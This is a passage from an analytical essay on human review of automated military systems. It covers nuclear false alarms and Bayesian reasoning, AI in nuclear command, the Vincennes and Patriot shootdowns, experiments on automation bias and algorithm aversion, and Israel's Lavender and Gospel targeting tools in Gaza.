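People also created the crises in which an alarm might be believed. Three weeks before Petrov's shift, Soviet forces shot down a South Korean airliner and killed 269 people. A 1990 US intelligence review concluded that Washington may have inadvertently put its relations with Moscow "on a hair trigger" in 1983, according to The World's *Declassified document casts a new light on Soviet war scare in 1983* (2015). In 1979, Soviet leader Leonid Brezhnev privately complained to Carter about the false alarm. American officials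 replied that his message was "inaccurate and unacceptable", wording that a State Department adviser thought gratuitously insulting.

So the computers amplified human errors. Their network spread a misplaced exercise to several headquarters at once, when it would otherwise have confused only the people in one room. The same network also gave officers the direct sensor data they used to expose the mistake.

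### Why most nuclear alarms are false

Even a very accurate warning system will produce mostly false alarms if real attacks are rare enough. Let p be the chance of an attack on a given day, d the chance that the system detects an attack, and f the chance that it raises an alarm on a day without one. Bayes' rule gives the chance that an alarm is real:

P(attack | alarm) = p × d / (p × d + (1 − p) × f)

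Suppose, with invented numbers, that an attack happens on one day in 100,000, and that the warning system detects 99.9% of attacks but raises a false alarm on one peaceful day in 1,000. Over a million days, it would raise about 10 correct alarms and about 1,000 false ones, so only about 1% of alarms would be real.

| Invented case | Chance of attack that day | Chance that the alarm is real |
|---|---|---|
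| One sensor | 1 in 100,000 | 1% |
| One sensor with a tenth of the false alarms | 1 in 100,000 | 9% |
| Two independent sensors that agree | 1 in 100,000 | 91% |
| One sensor during a severe crisis | 1 in 100 | 91% |

Adding a second, independent sensor helps more than making the first one ten times better. If the second sensor is as good as the first and detects nothing, the chance of an attack falls from 1% back to 1 in 100,000. The American officers reasoned roughly this way when they checked the satellites and radars.

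Their real workload also consisted of false alarms. Hart and Goldwater counted 147 missile display conferences about possible threats and four threat assessment conferences between January 1979 and June 1980, but no attacks occurred. Some alarms had real causes, including a decaying rocket body and a Soviet training launch.

A false alarm during a crisis is the most worrying case. When war really is likely, officers should take an alarm more seriously. But suppose leaders think the chance of attack is 1 in 100 when it is actually 1 in 100,000, because the two sides have misread each other in the way Jervis described. They will treat an alarm as 91% likely to be real when the true figure is 1%. A better sensor would reduce this error, but the two sides would still misread each other.

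False alarms can also make people too sceptical. Brown worried that officers might ignore a real warning after several false ones. Hart and Goldwater asked whether the staff could have handled a real attack if stray data had come first.

### Learning only from alarms that ended well

None of these alarms led to nuclear war, but if one had, there might be no historians to study it. A perfect record among survivors is therefore poor evidence that the safeguards were reliable. The record is also short. If each of the four threat assessment conferences had carried a one-in-ten chance of disaster, a figure invented for illustration, there would still have been about a 66% chance that all four ended well.

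Scott Sagan, a political scientist at Stanford, argues that the same faults could have been more dangerous during a political crisis or a Soviet missile test. Wright also thinks that low tension in 1979 helped officers doubt the warning. According to Russia Matters, General George Butler, who later led SAC, attributed the peaceful end of the Cold War to skill, luck and divine intervention, and suspected it was mostly divine intervention.

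The record still has some value, because survivors would remember smaller failures, such as bombers that took off toward their targets before someone recalled them. None of these alarms got that far, which is some evidence that the safeguards worked. However, people did send up fighters and command planes in response to false data, which is evidence against that.

### Where AI could enter nuclear command

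The head of US Strategic Command, SAC's successor, told Congress in March 2026 that AI was "now integral" to its mission, for analysing large amounts of data, according to Kimball's *Asserting Human Control to Reduce the Dangers of AI and Nuclear War* (2026). It is unclear from this quote whether AI helps to assess missile warnings. Kimball, who directs the Arms Control Association, an American advocacy group, thinks that putting AI into nuclear command will probably raise the risk of miscalculation.

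One use is *sensor fusion*, which combines data from many sensors into a single picture. Software could detect within seconds that a supposed mass attack had produced no heat and no radar tracks. But in 1980 officers found the error by comparing NORAD's processed numbers with direct sensor data. If they received only the combined picture, they could no longer make that comparison, and a software error would affect everything they saw.

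AI could also estimate how likely a warning is to be real. Nobody has data from an actual nuclear missile attack, so developers would have to train and test such a system largely on simulations and missile tests. The system might have rejected the random numbers of 1980, but the exercise data of 1979 would have been harder to reject because experts had designed it to resemble an attack. A system that judged only the pattern might have rated a real attack as more likely than the officers did.

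Software could give a president a list of possible responses, adjusted to the damage an attack had done. It could also defend communications networks against hackers or route messages around broken links. Kimball warns that if a military runs its nuclear and conventional forces over the same networks, a cyberattack aimed at the conventional forces could look like an attempt to disable its nuclear weapons.

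These uses could lengthen or shorten the time leaders have to decide. In 1979 the assessment took almost six minutes. If software had done it in one, leaders facing a real attack would have gained nearly five minutes of a 30-minute flight. The gain would matter even more for a missile from a nearby submarine, where older American radar gave only three to seven minutes of warning. But the extra minutes would help only if leaders spent them thinking, and they would lose that time if a fast assessment led everyone to expect a fast order.

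AI outside the command system could also shorten the time leaders have to decide whether to launch. If a country thinks a rival can use AI to find its submarines and mobile launchers, it may want to fire before it loses them. The political scientist James Fearon argues that countermeasures could defeat such tracking. In *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026), Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung reply that even an unjustified fear of a first strike could make a government quick to fire.

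Rendall and colleagues also accept that AI might make more rational decisions than frightened leaders. They doubt this is enough, because AI can miss things people grasp intuitively, adversaries can manipulate it, and leaders may rely on it too much. Experiments on automation bias and on language models in simulated nuclear crises are relevant to these worries, but none can reproduce a real nuclear decision.

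### Perimeter and automated threats

The Soviet Union went further than the United States in automating retaliation. In the 1980s it developed *Perimeter*, often called "Dead Hand", because it feared that an American strike would kill its leaders before they could respond. According to the National Security Archive, a few officers in a deep bunker could launch rockets if certain conditions were met, such as nuclear explosions and a loss of contact with political and military leaders. The rockets would transmit launch orders to missiles in their silos.

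Perimeter was semi-automatic because people in the bunker still had to act. Bruce Blair, a former US missile officer who studied nuclear command, was uneasy that the system was so automated and gave so few people so much power. Its current status is unclear from the declassified record.

A system like this could make leaders more patient, because they have less reason to fire on an unconfirmed warning if they know their forces will retaliate even after their deaths. But the system must recognize an attack correctly after communications have failed, when checking is hardest. The bunker officers would also be less able than Petrov to wait for more evidence if they believed all their superiors were dead.

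Automation might also attract governments that want to frighten an opponent. A human leader may back down from a nuclear threat, because carrying it out could be suicidal. A leader who hands the launch to a machine can claim to be unable to back down. Joshua Schwartz and Michael Horowitz tested this idea in *Out of the Loop Again* (2025), using survey experiments with British members of parliament and the British public. Participants considered a crisis in which Russia invaded Estonia. Some versions included a vague nuclear threat, some an explicit one, and some a threat involving an automated launch system.

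In the public samples, explicit threats were more credible and more effective than vague ones, and automated threats were more credible than explicit threats under human control. Automated threats also had disadvantages for the country that made them. There is weaker evidence that they make an opponent more likely to give way. In a second study, designed as a harder test, the difference was in the expected direction but was not statistically significant.

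Survey answers about an imagined crisis may not predict what a government would do in a real one. Still, the finding identifies an incentive to automate apart from speed or accuracy, which is that a threat is more believable when nobody can stop the launch. The inability to stop it would also make a false alarm so dangerous. The threat works only if adversaries know about the system, and the Soviet government kept Perimeter secret, so it could do little to deter them.

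### What governments have promised

All five nuclear powers that the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty recognizes have endorsed human control in some form, and so have India and Pakistan. The Arms Control Association's *“Human in the Loop” and Nuclear Weapons Use at a Glance* collects the statements, which differ in what they cover:

| Who | When | What the statement covers |
|---|---|---|
| US, Britain and France | August 2022 | All actions critical to "informing and executing" decisions on nuclear use |
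| Joe Biden and Xi Jinping | November 2024 | The decision to use nuclear weapons |
| US Congress | 2025 defence act | "Positive human actions" in carrying out the president's decisions |
| China | November 2025 | Human control of all relevant weapons systems |
| India | February 2026 | Decisions about nuclear weapons |
| US | May 2026 | Informing and executing the president's decisions to start or end nuclear use |
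| Russia | 2026 | A "decisive role" for human involvement and judgement |

The Trump administration's statement of May 2026 largely kept the position the Biden administration published in 2022. The act of Congress states a policy that AI should not compromise the principle of human action. In December 2025, the UN General Assembly passed a non-binding resolution urging nuclear states to publish policies that keep AI in their command systems under human control and prevent it from initiating decisions on nuclear use by itself.

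The pledges most clearly exclude a machine that launches nuclear weapons on its own. The Biden–Xi statement does not mention the information given to the decision-maker. Software could therefore assess the warning, recommend retaliation and rank the targets, and a president who approved its advice within a minute would still have made the decision. The American, British and French wording is broader because it includes "informing" a decision, but it does not specify how much a person must check, so an officer reading out an AI-written summary might count as human involvement.

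The Arms Control Association says the nuclear states have not agreed on definitions or on limits for particular AI tools, and the major powers are not actively discussing how to put the principle into practice. Russia opposes using the phrase "meaningful human control" in international agreements because it has no clear legal definition. Rendall and colleagues doubt that every nuclear state would keep its promise, especially a weaker one that feared losing its ability to retaliate.

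Kimball proposes more specific rules, under which governments would keep AI that assesses warnings physically disconnected from launch authority and would not use AI to choose nuclear targets. Disconnection would prevent a false warning from launching a missile directly, but it would have changed little in 1979 or 1980, when the warning computers could not launch anything and the danger was that people would believe a false warning. A rule that SAC adopted after the June alarms addresses that danger better. Under most conditions, SAC's duty officer had to compare NORAD's warning with the direct sensor data before alerting the bomber force.

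## The USS Vincennes, the Patriot and experiments on trust in machine advice

The officers who exposed the false nuclear alarms could compare the computer's warning with data from the sensors. In two later accidents, crews under far more pressure shot down aircraft that posed no threat to them. In July 1988 the American cruiser USS Vincennes destroyed an Iranian airliner, killing all 290 people on board. In March and April 2003, American Patriot missile batteries shot down a British and an American aircraft, killing three airmen. The official inquiries gave a different explanation for the Vincennes, and a more complicated one for the Patriot, than the one commentators often give, that people trusted a machine too much.

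### The airliner over the Strait of Hormuz

The Vincennes carried Aegis, a system that tracks aircraft by radar, displays them to the crew and guides the ship's missiles. On 3 July 1988 the ship was fighting Iranian gunboats near the Strait of Hormuz when Iran Air Flight 655 took off from Bandar Abbas for Dubai. Iranian military aircraft also used the airport there. The crew mistook the airliner for an F-14 fighter coming to attack them, and fired two missiles at it about seven minutes after take-off.

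Rear Admiral William Fogarty, who led the US military's investigation, concluded that Aegis had worked as designed and had supplied accurate data. Recordings from the ship's computers showed that the plane was climbing steadily inside a commercial air corridor. Its transponder, which identifies an aircraft to radar, was sending the kind of code that airliners use. But sailors told the captain, Will Rogers, that the plane was descending towards the ship.

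The error seems to have started with a real signal from the wrong aircraft. An operator reported a military code that the crew associated with Iranian F-14s. The code may have come from a military plane at Bandar Abbas, because the operator had left his equipment set to the airport's distance while the airliner flew away. Once some of the crew expected an F-14, they unconsciously distorted later data to fit that expectation. Fogarty called this "scenario fulfillment", and it closely resembles the confirmation bias behind the Kabul strike.

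The crew had evidence that the plane was not an F-14. One officer called out that it might be commercial, and Rogers acknowledged him. The ship had picked up no signals from an F-14's radar. The captain of a nearby frigate, USS Sides, had judged the same aircraft to be no threat. But Rogers had less than four minutes between learning of the plane and deciding to fire, and his ship was in a gun battle at the time.

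The displays made the mistake easier. The large screens in front of Rogers did not show altitude, so someone had to read it from a smaller screen and compare successive numbers to tell whether a plane was climbing. Admiral William Crowe, then the top US military officer, recommended improving the displays when he endorsed Fogarty's report. Later analysts suggested that track numbers may also have misled the crew. Aegis had changed the airliner's track number when the two ships' data merged, and the old number went to a distant American plane that really was descending. A sailor who looked up the old number would have read out the wrong plane's altitude. If that happened, the software was more at fault than Fogarty concluded.

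P. W. Singer wrote in *Wired for War* (2009) that the crew trusted the computer over the hard data, but the hard data also came from the computer. Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment?*, claim nearly the opposite, that Aegis correctly identified the plane as a civilian airliner and the crew rejected its output. They use this as an example of the harm algorithm aversion can do. In Fogarty's account, Aegis made no such identification for the crew to reject. It displayed an altitude, a speed and a code, and people had to draw the conclusion themselves.

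Fogarty's report has its own weaknesses. The military was investigating itself and had reasons to protect an expensive new system. The public version also left out that the Vincennes was in Iranian waters, which Crowe acknowledged in 1992. The finding that the plane was climbing is much more reliable, since it rests on recordings and on what the crew of the Sides observed.

### The Patriot batteries in Iraq

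A Patriot battery is a ground-based air defence unit whose computer classifies objects on radar by features such as speed and flight path. The computer can recommend a shot to the crew or, in automatic mode, fire by itself. On 23 March 2003, a battery in Kuwait classified a returning British Tornado jet as an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radars. The crew had about a minute to decide, thought the missile was coming for them, and fired.

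The British board of inquiry (2004) found many causes. The computer's criteria covered anti-radiation missiles from all over the world instead of the few that Iraq might have had. The Tornado did not answer the battery's electronic challenge, which friendly aircraft should do automatically, probably because of a power fault. The battery's communications equipment had not arrived, so the crew could not see the wider picture of the airspace. Their training had concentrated on generic threats and covered little about how to recognize a false alarm. The board thought that if the crew had waited, the computer would probably have reclassified the aircraft as its path changed.

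This crew trusted the machine, but that was hardly automation bias, because they had very little other evidence to make them doubt it. The one independent check, the electronic challenge, seemed to confirm the threat, so a more sceptical crew might have fired too.

The second shoot-down, on 2 April, killed the pilot of a US Navy F/A-18 that the system had mistaken for a ballistic missile. According to Paul Scharre's *Army of None* (2018), a battalion officer ordered a battery to ready its launchers. The battery was in automatic mode, so it fired as soon as the launchers were ready. The officer had not meant to order a shot, and nobody reviewed it before the battery fired.

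The Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, found in a 2005 report on the Patriot's performance that the system's operating procedure was largely automatic and that the Army had trained operators to trust the software. That made sense against a heavy missile attack, but in Iraq the batteries engaged only nine ballistic missiles, while coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties. The radars therefore had far more chances to mistake a friendly aircraft for an enemy than to detect a real missile. Nuclear warning systems likewise have far more chances to raise a false alarm than to detect a real attack.

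Horowitz and Kahn describe the Patriot accidents as a cascade of human and machine failures. In their account, an error in the automated aid started the cascade, and a habit of defaulting to automatic settings made it worse. That habit came from the organization. Kahn and colleagues argue similarly that if procedures require staff to trust an AI algorithm more than its accuracy warrants, the cause of a bad result lies with senior commanders rather than with operator bias.

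### Friend or enemy: experiments with aircraft

To measure how often people defer to bad advice, which neither accident shows, researchers have to deliberately give many people wrong advice. In a flight simulator experiment from the early 1990s, an automated checklist told pilots to shut down the engine that was not on fire. Three-quarters of them did so, compared with a quarter of those using a traditional checklist. In NASA's flight-deck experiments, crews with automated cues also talked to each other less before they acted, according to an essay for the Modern War Institute by Michael Hay, a US Army research psychologist.

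Horowitz and Kahn published a much larger study in 2024. They surveyed 1,000 adults in each of nine countries, including the United States, China, Russia and Japan. After five practice rounds, participants looked at ten aircraft, some partly hidden, and had seven or ten seconds to decide whether each belonged to their own military or an enemy's. In most rounds they then received a recommendation and could change their answer. The researchers randomly varied whether the advice came from a human analyst or an AI algorithm, whether the adviser was well tested or still in testing, and whether the advice was correct.

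People changed their answer in 23% of the rounds with advice. A well-tested human analyst persuaded them most often, but when the adviser was still in testing, they preferred the algorithm to the human. Their reliance on AI depended on how much they knew about it. Those with the least background in AI switched in about 20% of rounds, those with some background in 25%, and those with the most in 16%. Horowitz and Kahn interpret the peak in the middle group as the overconfidence of beginners, who know enough to trust a system but not enough to recognize its limits.

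A good reviewer should change their answer when it was wrong and the advice is right. So the curve shows how much people relied on AI, but it doesn't establish that the people who knew most about AI relied on it the right amount.

Kahn and colleagues repeated the experiment in May 2025 with 236 cadets at the US Military Academy at West Point. They compared the cadets with the 702 members of the public from the earlier survey who were 25 or younger and had attended university. To measure automation bias, they used only the easier rounds, in which participants could check the aircraft against a guide. Cadets followed wrong AI advice in 3.9% of these rounds and the public in 9.0%, counting rounds in which the advice was correct. Using a statistical model, the researchers estimated that when the advice was wrong, cadets followed it 8.3% of the time and the public 18.2%.

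The cadets also sensibly switched almost twice as often for a well-tested adviser as for one still in testing. It made little difference to them whether the adviser was a person or an algorithm.

The reason the cadets did better is less clear. In the practice rounds the public identified 52% of the aircraft correctly, barely better than chance, while the cadets identified 77%. Someone who is guessing has good reason to take advice. The cadets still did better when the researchers controlled for practice scores, so skill probably isn't the whole explanation. But the public took the survey in 2022 and the cadets in 2025, after chatbots had become widespread, which makes the effect of military training hard to isolate. Horowitz also said in Defense One's *West Pointers can be trained to better evaluate, appreciate AI, study finds* (2026) that the cadets' training was "probably not representative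 of the average military right now".

The study's other main result is less certain. Both groups seemed to reject correct AI advice in about 45% of rounds, which would make algorithm aversion far more common than automation bias. Kahn and colleagues say this test covers rounds in which the advice contradicted the participant's first answer. But they count 1,592 such rounds for the public, about as many as all the easier rounds with AI advice. If the count includes rounds in which the participant and the algorithm agreed, someone who was right from the start and kept that answer would be classified as averse.

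### Whether to strike: experiments with soldiers

*Black Box Warfare*, published in the Journal of Conflict Resolution in July 2026, came closer to real targeting. The researchers replicated an AI decision-support system that a military had used to select targets, and tested the replica in two experiments with 2,015 Israeli military personnel. The abstract reports strong evidence of algorithm aversion, especially when a strike would cause high collateral damage (harm to civilians and their property). Explaining the system's recommendations reduced the aversion.

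*The Effect of Military AI on Contemporary Battlefields* (Shereshevsky, 2026) gives more detail on what appears to be the same research, which Shereshevsky carried out with Ryan Shandler and Michael Gross. Participants approved strikes more readily when the information came from human intelligence officers than from a decision-support system. The gap disappeared when participants received more detailed information. Shereshevsky says the team found no evidence of automation bias, though he warns that this is one study with clear limits. He criticizes legal scholars who assume, without testing it, that the human reviewer is a rubber stamp.

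The result is a serious problem for the claim that soldiers automatically defer to computers. But it compares two sources of advice, and people can trust one less than the other while still approving too many proposals from both. Suppose reviewers approve 90% of the strikes that human analysts propose and 80% of those that a machine proposes. They would count as averse to the machine even though they approve most of its proposals.

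A preference for human analysts could also be reasonable. We could call it aversion in the strict sense only if we knew the machine's advice was at least as good. For the same reason, the higher approval that explanations produced may not be an improvement. An explanation improves the decision if it helps a reviewer see which recommendations are sound. But if it only makes every recommendation look more professional, as when an analyst used AI to format the false report about the Chinese ship, it makes errors harder to catch.

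An Australian experiment in 2024 tested decisions that each had a right answer. For *The Influence of Vision AI on Ethical Decision-Making in Military Contexts*, Boshuijzen-van Burken, Baker and colleagues showed trainee officers short videos through the sights of a simulated remote weapon. A stranger approached a fellow soldier and produced a gun or a harmless object, and the trainee had to shoot or hold fire. Some clips carried a correct or incorrect label like those an AI vision system adds to a screen. The labels made no difference among the first 54 trainees. The researchers suspected that the pictures were too clear, so they blurred the clips and tested 27 more trainees.

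The labels still had no statistically significant effect. In one set of clips, an oddly shaped camera that looked like a weapon mattered most. When the pictures were clear, the stranger wore a soldier's uniform and the label was incorrect, the researchers' model gave a 94% chance of a correct decision if he held a rifle and 32% if he held the camera. Advocates hope AI will prevent mistakes like taking a camera for a weapon, but a correct label did not reliably help. Many trainees said they stopped trusting the labels after the first error they noticed.

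The blurred round had only 27 people, however, so the experiment could have missed a sizeable effect. It also didn't put the trainees under much pressure. Each clip lasted about 20 seconds, and several trainees complained that nothing felt urgent.

### Why the results point in different directions

Part of the disagreement comes from the order in which people saw the evidence and the machine's advice. Horowitz and Kahn's participants gave their own answer before they received advice, so they had a position to defend. The Australian trainees could see the stranger for themselves. A commander who reviews a list of recommended targets often starts with the machine's answer and has no earlier judgement to compare it with.

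High stakes can also push people towards either caution or firing. In the Israeli experiments, a wrong approval could kill civilians, while a refusal put nobody in the room at risk, which encourages caution. For the Patriot crew, wrongly holding fire could have meant their own deaths, and Rogers believed his ship faced the same danger. So the finding that people become more averse to algorithms as the stakes rise may hold for planned strikes but not for self-defence, where people fear ignoring a real attack.

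Experience with a particular system matters as well as knowledge of AI in general. The Australian trainees saw frequent mistakes and quickly became sceptical. In the nine-country survey and at West Point, the researchers decided at random whether the advice was right. A military would not field a system that was wrong so often. Users of a more accurate system see fewer mistakes to keep them alert. Kahn and colleagues cite a 2016 review by David Lyell and Enrico Coiera, which found more errors from automation bias when the automation was consistently accurate than when its accuracy varied. People can therefore become less careful in reviewing a system's advice as the system improves. The better system may still do less harm overall if its errors fall faster than the reviewers' attention.

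Time pressure might explain some of the rest, but none of these experiments tested it properly. Horowitz and Kahn made the harder rounds both shorter and more obscure, and people switched more in them, so it is impossible to tell how much time pressure contributed.

### From a survey to a command centre

The typical cadet finished the survey, which covered ten aircraft and questions about AI, in 12 minutes. Staff in a wartime command centre may review hundreds of targets over days with little sleep, while their commander waits for the list. Hay argues that academic studies cannot capture the wartime mixture of fatigue, danger and broken communications. He also describes an incentive to defer that no survey reproduces. An officer who overrules the machine and is wrong may look reckless, whereas one who follows it can say that he used the best tool available.

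This is why the experiments don't refute reports of approvals in as little as 20 seconds in Gaza, or of overconfidence in Maven, the US targeting platform. People can distrust algorithms in an experiment and still approve their recommendations at work, because the procedure leaves them no time to do anything else. Amoroso, Mauri and Tamburrini, in *Warfare at AI Speed and the Extended Meaningful Human Control Problem*, argue that time pressure, limited attention and opaque software can together leave the person who formally decides with little influence over the decision. On their account, this can happen even to a reviewer who doesn't particularly trust machines.

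The surveys by Kahn and colleagues were also limited to errors of *commission*, in which someone follows bad advice. They could not measure errors of *omission*, in which someone fails to act because the system gave no alert. For example, if software normally flags hospitals, a tired reviewer may take the absence of a flag as proof that a building isn't a hospital.

Even a reviewer who distrusts the machine is not much of a safeguard without a way to tell its good recommendations from its bad ones. Suppose a system recommends 500 targets, of which 25 are wrong. These are invented numbers:

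| Reviewer | Wrong targets rejected | Correct targets rejected | Wrong targets approved | Share of approved targets that are wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Approves everything | 0% | 0% | 25 | 5% |
| Suspicious, but has no other evidence | 40% | 40% | 15 | 5% |
| Has independent evidence and time to use it | 80% | 5% | 5 | about 1% |

The suspicious reviewer prevents 10 mistaken attacks, but only by rejecting two-fifths of all targets, and each approved target is as likely to be wrong as before. If the commander then asks for more targets to replace the rejected ones, the replacements lead to another 10 mistaken attacks. The informed reviewer prevents 20 and rejects few correct targets. Most of the experiments measured how suspicious people are, which is little evidence of how well they can tell correct targets from mistaken ones.

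Human review can therefore be a safeguard when reviewers have evidence that did not pass through the same software, have enough time to examine it, and can say no without penalty. The officers of 1979 and 1980 had direct sensor data. Rogers also had accurate data, and a colleague who raised the right doubt, but he had less than four minutes and displays that hid the most important fact. The Tornado's crew died because a battery with almost no independent information had to decide in a minute. Requiring another person to approve the shot would have helped little. Narrower criteria in the software and a working link to headquarters would probably have helped more.

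Some of these conditions are easy to provide. A procedure can require reviewers to record their own judgement before they see the machine's advice, as Horowitz and Kahn's participants did. A display can show that a plane is climbing or that a building's record is five years old. Time is much harder to provide, because commanders buy these systems partly to save it. Shereshevsky compares a hypothetical human process that finds 100 lawful targets a year with an AI system that generates 50 a day. He worries that attacking all the AI system's targets could cause destruction that armies previously lacked the capacity to inflict, even if every target is lawful. Checking targets one at a time would not prevent that destruction.

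A military could also test how good its reviewers are. Airport security agencies project images of fake weapons onto X-ray screens to see whether staff notice them. An army could similarly plant false targets in its exercises and count how many the reviewers approve and how many genuine targets they refuse, first when rested and then after two nights without sleep. Hay wants the US Army to study soldiers and AI under this kind of strain at its combat training centres. He writes that the Army still does not know how automation bias will appear in units under the stress of combat.

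## Israel's target-recommendation systems in Gaza

On 7 October 2023, Hamas and other armed groups killed nearly 1,200 people in Israel and took more than 250 hostages. The Israel Defense Forces (IDF) then came under pressure to find thousands of targets. In the bombing of Gaza that followed, Israeli intelligence used two systems, Habsora (Hebrew for "the Gospel") and Lavender. Most of what outsiders know about their use comes from unnamed officers, and the IDF disputes much of it.

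### From phone data to an air strike

The Gospel deals with buildings and other fixed targets, and Lavender deals with people, according to IEMed (2025), a Mediterranean research institute. The Gospel cross-references phone calls, satellite images and mobile phone locations, according to Ynet's summary of a New York Times investigation. It then suggests places for an analyst to examine. If several reports about a suspect mention the same address, the Gospel can connect them. Opinio Juris' *Expedient or Reckless?* (2024) points out that in Gaza this address would probably be the suspect's family home.

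Lavender reportedly scores people in Gaza from 1 to 100 by how well they match suspected members of Hamas or Palestinian Islamic Jihad, a smaller armed group. Developers give the software data about these suspected members, and it finds patterns they share, for instance in how they use their phones. Officers choose a cutoff, and everyone who scores above it goes on the list. Fortune (2024) relays a claim that Lavender's training data included civil defence workers. If so, someone could have scored higher for having the ordinary phone habits of a rescue worker.

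According to the officers, someone then briefly checks the name, and a tool called "Where's Daddy?" signals when the suspect has gone home. Staff estimate how many civilians a strike would kill, a commander approves the strike, and an aircraft bombs the house.

The IDF (2024) describes Lavender as a "general-purpose database" that organizes existing intelligence about members of armed groups, and says the Gospel suggests objects for an analyst to research. It says the analyst must examine the evidence independently, and an authorized intelligence officer must approve the target. A military source told JNS, a Jewish news agency, that planners and lawyers also review each strike before a commander decides, and that new information can still change the decision.

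### Where to put the cutoff

Suppose that officers score 100,000 men, of whom 5,000 are fighters. These numbers are invented:

| Lowest score on the list | Fighters listed | Others listed | Total | Share listed wrongly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90 | 2,500 | 100 | 2,600 | 4% |
| 80 | 4,000 | 440 | 4,440 | 10% |
| 70 | 4,500 | 2,000 | 6,500 | 31% |

A cutoff of 80 wrongly lists fewer than one in 200 of the men who are not fighters, but Gaza has so many such men that they still make up a tenth of the list. Lowering the cutoff to 70 adds 2,060 names, about three-quarters of them wrongly. An army that has worked through the high scores and wants more targets will therefore add a larger share of men who are not fighters, even with the same software.

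Where to put the cutoff depends on how many wrongly listed people a commander will accept for each additional fighter, which the software cannot determine. People also decide who counts as a fighter. If the officers checking the list regard a civil defence worker as a member of Hamas, they will record the listing as correct when someone else would consider it a mistake.

### What the officers claimed and what the IDF denied

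Abraham (2024) published the main claims in *‘Lavender’*, an article in the Israeli magazines +972 and Local Call. In it, six intelligence officers who said they had used AI to find targets in the Gaza war described the war's first weeks.

| Subject | Unnamed officers | IDF |
|---|---|---|
| The list | Lavender marked as many as 37,000 Palestinians as suspected militants | Lavender is a database, and a person's inclusion is not enough to make them a target |
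| Errors | About 10% of the people marked | The tools reduce the risk of errors (the IDF gives no rate) |
| Review | One officer spent about 20 seconds on each target, to make sure it was a man | An analyst must examine each target and an officer must approve it |
| Expected civilian deaths | Up to 15 or 20 for a junior member, more than 100 for a top commander | Thresholds determine who must approve a strike, and a commander must judge each one separately |

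The IDF mostly describes its rules, while the officers describe what people did, so both columns could be accurate if staff broke the rules under pressure. The New York Times reported in December 2024 that some units had treated a listing in Lavender as enough to confirm that someone was a militant. The IDF (2025) replied that it knew of no such cases, that any would breach its protocols, and that the claim came from three officers out of more than 100 people interviewed.

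The newspaper's investigation is the strongest outside support for parts of Abraham's account, because it also drew on dozens of military records. The 2026 documentary *NAZA*, in which 24 Israeli soldiers describe the bombing, is less independent, since Abraham co-directed it. One interviewee puts Lavender's error rate at 15% and says it linked 60,000 to 70,000 phone numbers to Hamas members. *NAZA's claims about IDF conduct in Gaza are grave*, in the Times of Israel, objects that the film rarely identifies a speaker's role, which makes it hard to tell whether several people with direct knowledge support a claim. The film-makers answer that they verified their sources' identities and the cases the sources described, and that editors at the Guardian, which produced the film, had access to the raw material.

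The existence of both tools and the use of numerical thresholds for civilian harm are no longer in dispute, but the error rate is still only a claim. *The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza*, from the British defence institute RUSI, notes that outsiders cannot verify either side's account without access to the systems.

### How many more targets?

Of the four quantities in the harm model, these tools most clearly changed N, the number of decisions. Aviv Kohavi, who led the IDF until January 2023, said that the targeting division, which uses the Gospel, had gone from 50 targets a year in Gaza to 100 a day in the war of May 2021, which would be a 730-fold increase. Tal Mimran, an Israeli lecturer who has worked with the government on targeting, gave NPR a lower estimate. He thought 20 officers might find 50 to 100 targets in 300 days, while the Gospel might find about 200 in 10 to 12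 days, which is 50 to 120 times faster. Only about 200 of the 1,500 targets that Israel struck in 2021 reportedly came from the Gospel, so we can't infer from the system's speed how much of a bombing campaign depended on it.

People wanted more targets before the software supplied them. Ben Daniel (2026), in *Israel’s leaders vowed to wipe out Gaza. AI made it possible*, repeats an Israeli newspaper's account of a cabinet meeting about two days into the war. When the chief of staff said the air force had struck 1,500 targets, Prime Minister Benjamin Netanyahu asked why it wasn't 5,000. The chief of staff answered that the army did not have that many approved targets. By 10 November the IDF said it had attacked 15,000, more than twice as many as in the 51-day war of 2014 and at least about three times as many a day.

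Ben Daniel concludes that Israel could not have killed on this scale without AI. But in the same account, Netanyahu said he didn't care about targets and told the general to bring down buildings. A government that wanted this could have bombed without a target list, as air forces did when they destroyed whole cities in the Second World War. Ben Daniel's better argument is that the IDF required an approved target for each strike, and the software helped supply enough of them for mass bombing to look like thousands of separate, legally defensible decisions. If a shortage of approved targets would have held the army back, the tools added greatly to the destruction. If commanders would have relaxed the requirement instead, the tools may have added much less, and might even have steered some bombs away from people with no link to Hamas.

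### Twenty seconds or half an hour

The share of wrong decisions, e, is harder to assess. If Lavender's reported error rate of 10% is right, about 3,700 of the 37,000 people listed were listed wrongly. We don't know how many of them the IDF attacked. We also don't know how often Israeli analysts without Lavender would have wrongly identified people as junior members of Hamas, so even if the 10% were confirmed, we couldn't tell whether Lavender raised or lowered e.

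Six Israeli officers told the New York Times that the databases behind such systems sometimes contained outdated information, according to Ynet. After the 2021 war, the Jewish Institute for National Security of America, a Washington think tank, found that the Gospel's training data contained examples of targets but not of innocent places, because analysts had discarded the intelligence they judged not to show a target.

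Reviewers could have compensated for some of this. By confirming that a target was a man, they could remove women from the list, but they couldn't tell whether he was a shopkeeper or a fighter. If they checked nothing else, c, the share of errors caught, was close to zero for wrongly listed men. In that case, it hardly matters that Israeli personnel distrusted machine advice in Shereshevsky's experiments.

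The haste was probably avoidable. Checking 37,000 names for 20 seconds each takes about 206 hours, or three weeks for one officer working ten-hour shifts. At half an hour each, the checks would take 18,500 hours, or the same three weeks for about 90 officers. Kohavi described a targeting division with hundreds of officers and soldiers. Half an hour may be too little to confirm someone's identity, and the division's staff had other work in a war that had begun with a surprise attack. Still, the army could probably have given each name far more than 20 seconds if it had accepted fewer strikes or assigned more reviewers. *Expedient or Reckless?* similarly suggests that the tools might be a useful start if the IDF had enough analysts to investigate each recommendation.

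There is some evidence that reviewers stopped strikes. Defence sources told Ynet that commanders had rejected hundreds of proposed targets, partly because of the expected harm to civilians. But we can infer little about c from this figure, because we would need to know how many targets were proposed, and commanders may have rejected some strikes on correctly identified fighters as disproportionate.

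### Civilian deaths when the target is correct

At 1 p.m. on 7 October, the first day of the war, the IDF issued an order letting mid-ranking officers approve attacks that risked killing up to 20 civilians, even when the target was a low-ranking fighter, according to *Israeli Soldiers Describe How Palestinian Families Came to Be Counted* (2026). A soldier in *NAZA* remembers 20 as the usual figure for junior members of Hamas.

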